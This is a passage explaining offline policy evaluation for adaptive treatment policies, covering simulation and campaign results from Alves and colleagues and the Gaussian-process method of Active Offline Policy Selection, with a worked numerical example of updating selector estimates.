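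In one simulated scenario, treatment helped one group of cases, harmed another and made no difference to a third. The adaptive policies achieved 346 to 352 successes in 500 decisions, about as many as a policy that knew the true success rates (350). Giving every case the same treatment achieved about 234. When all cases responded alike, the adaptive policies did no better than always using the better treatment. In old data from real campaigns, adaptive policies had a clear advantage in a large advertising test but not in an email campaign with 64,000 customers.

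The method can therefore indicate whether adapting to the case is worthwhile, but it is much less useful for choosing between good adaptive policies. Because the offline estimates describe fixed rules, Alves and colleagues recommend using them for screening rather than to rank policies that keep learning exactly. Their simulation was also a best case, because the policies had already trained on data with the same success rates they later encountered. A selector that starts a 20-step campaign with no data, by contrast, still has most of its learning to do.

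In *Active Offline Policy Selection*, Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues combine estimates from old data with a few live trials. They fit a Gaussian process to the values of all the candidate policies, treating each estimate from old data as a noisy observation. They use the model to help choose which policy to run next, and each live result updates the estimates for all the candidates. Policies that take similar actions in the same situations get correlated values, so a trial of one is also evidence about the others. A laboratory could measure this similarity with shadow recordings, by giving every candidate the same histories and comparing their proposals.

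Suppose the estimate for selector Q from the old data is 95 per cent, with a standard deviation of 6 points, and a live campaign with the same amount of noise ends at 85. The estimate for Q then falls to 90, halfway between the two. If the estimate for a similar selector has the same uncertainty and a correlation of 0.8 with the estimate for Q, it falls by 4 points without a trial of that selector.

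Konyushkova and colleagues run trials on the most promising policies, which are not always the ones whose estimates from the old data are most uncertain. A selector estimated at 60 with a standard deviation of 10 is unlikely to beat one at 91 with a standard deviation of 2, so a trial of it would probably be wasted, despite its greater uncertainty. Testing Q is more useful because the result could decide which selector the laboratory adopts. On several benchmarks with many candidates, the combined method did better than either old-data estimates or live trials alone. Each live trial was one complete run of a policy, which for a laboratory would be a full campaign.
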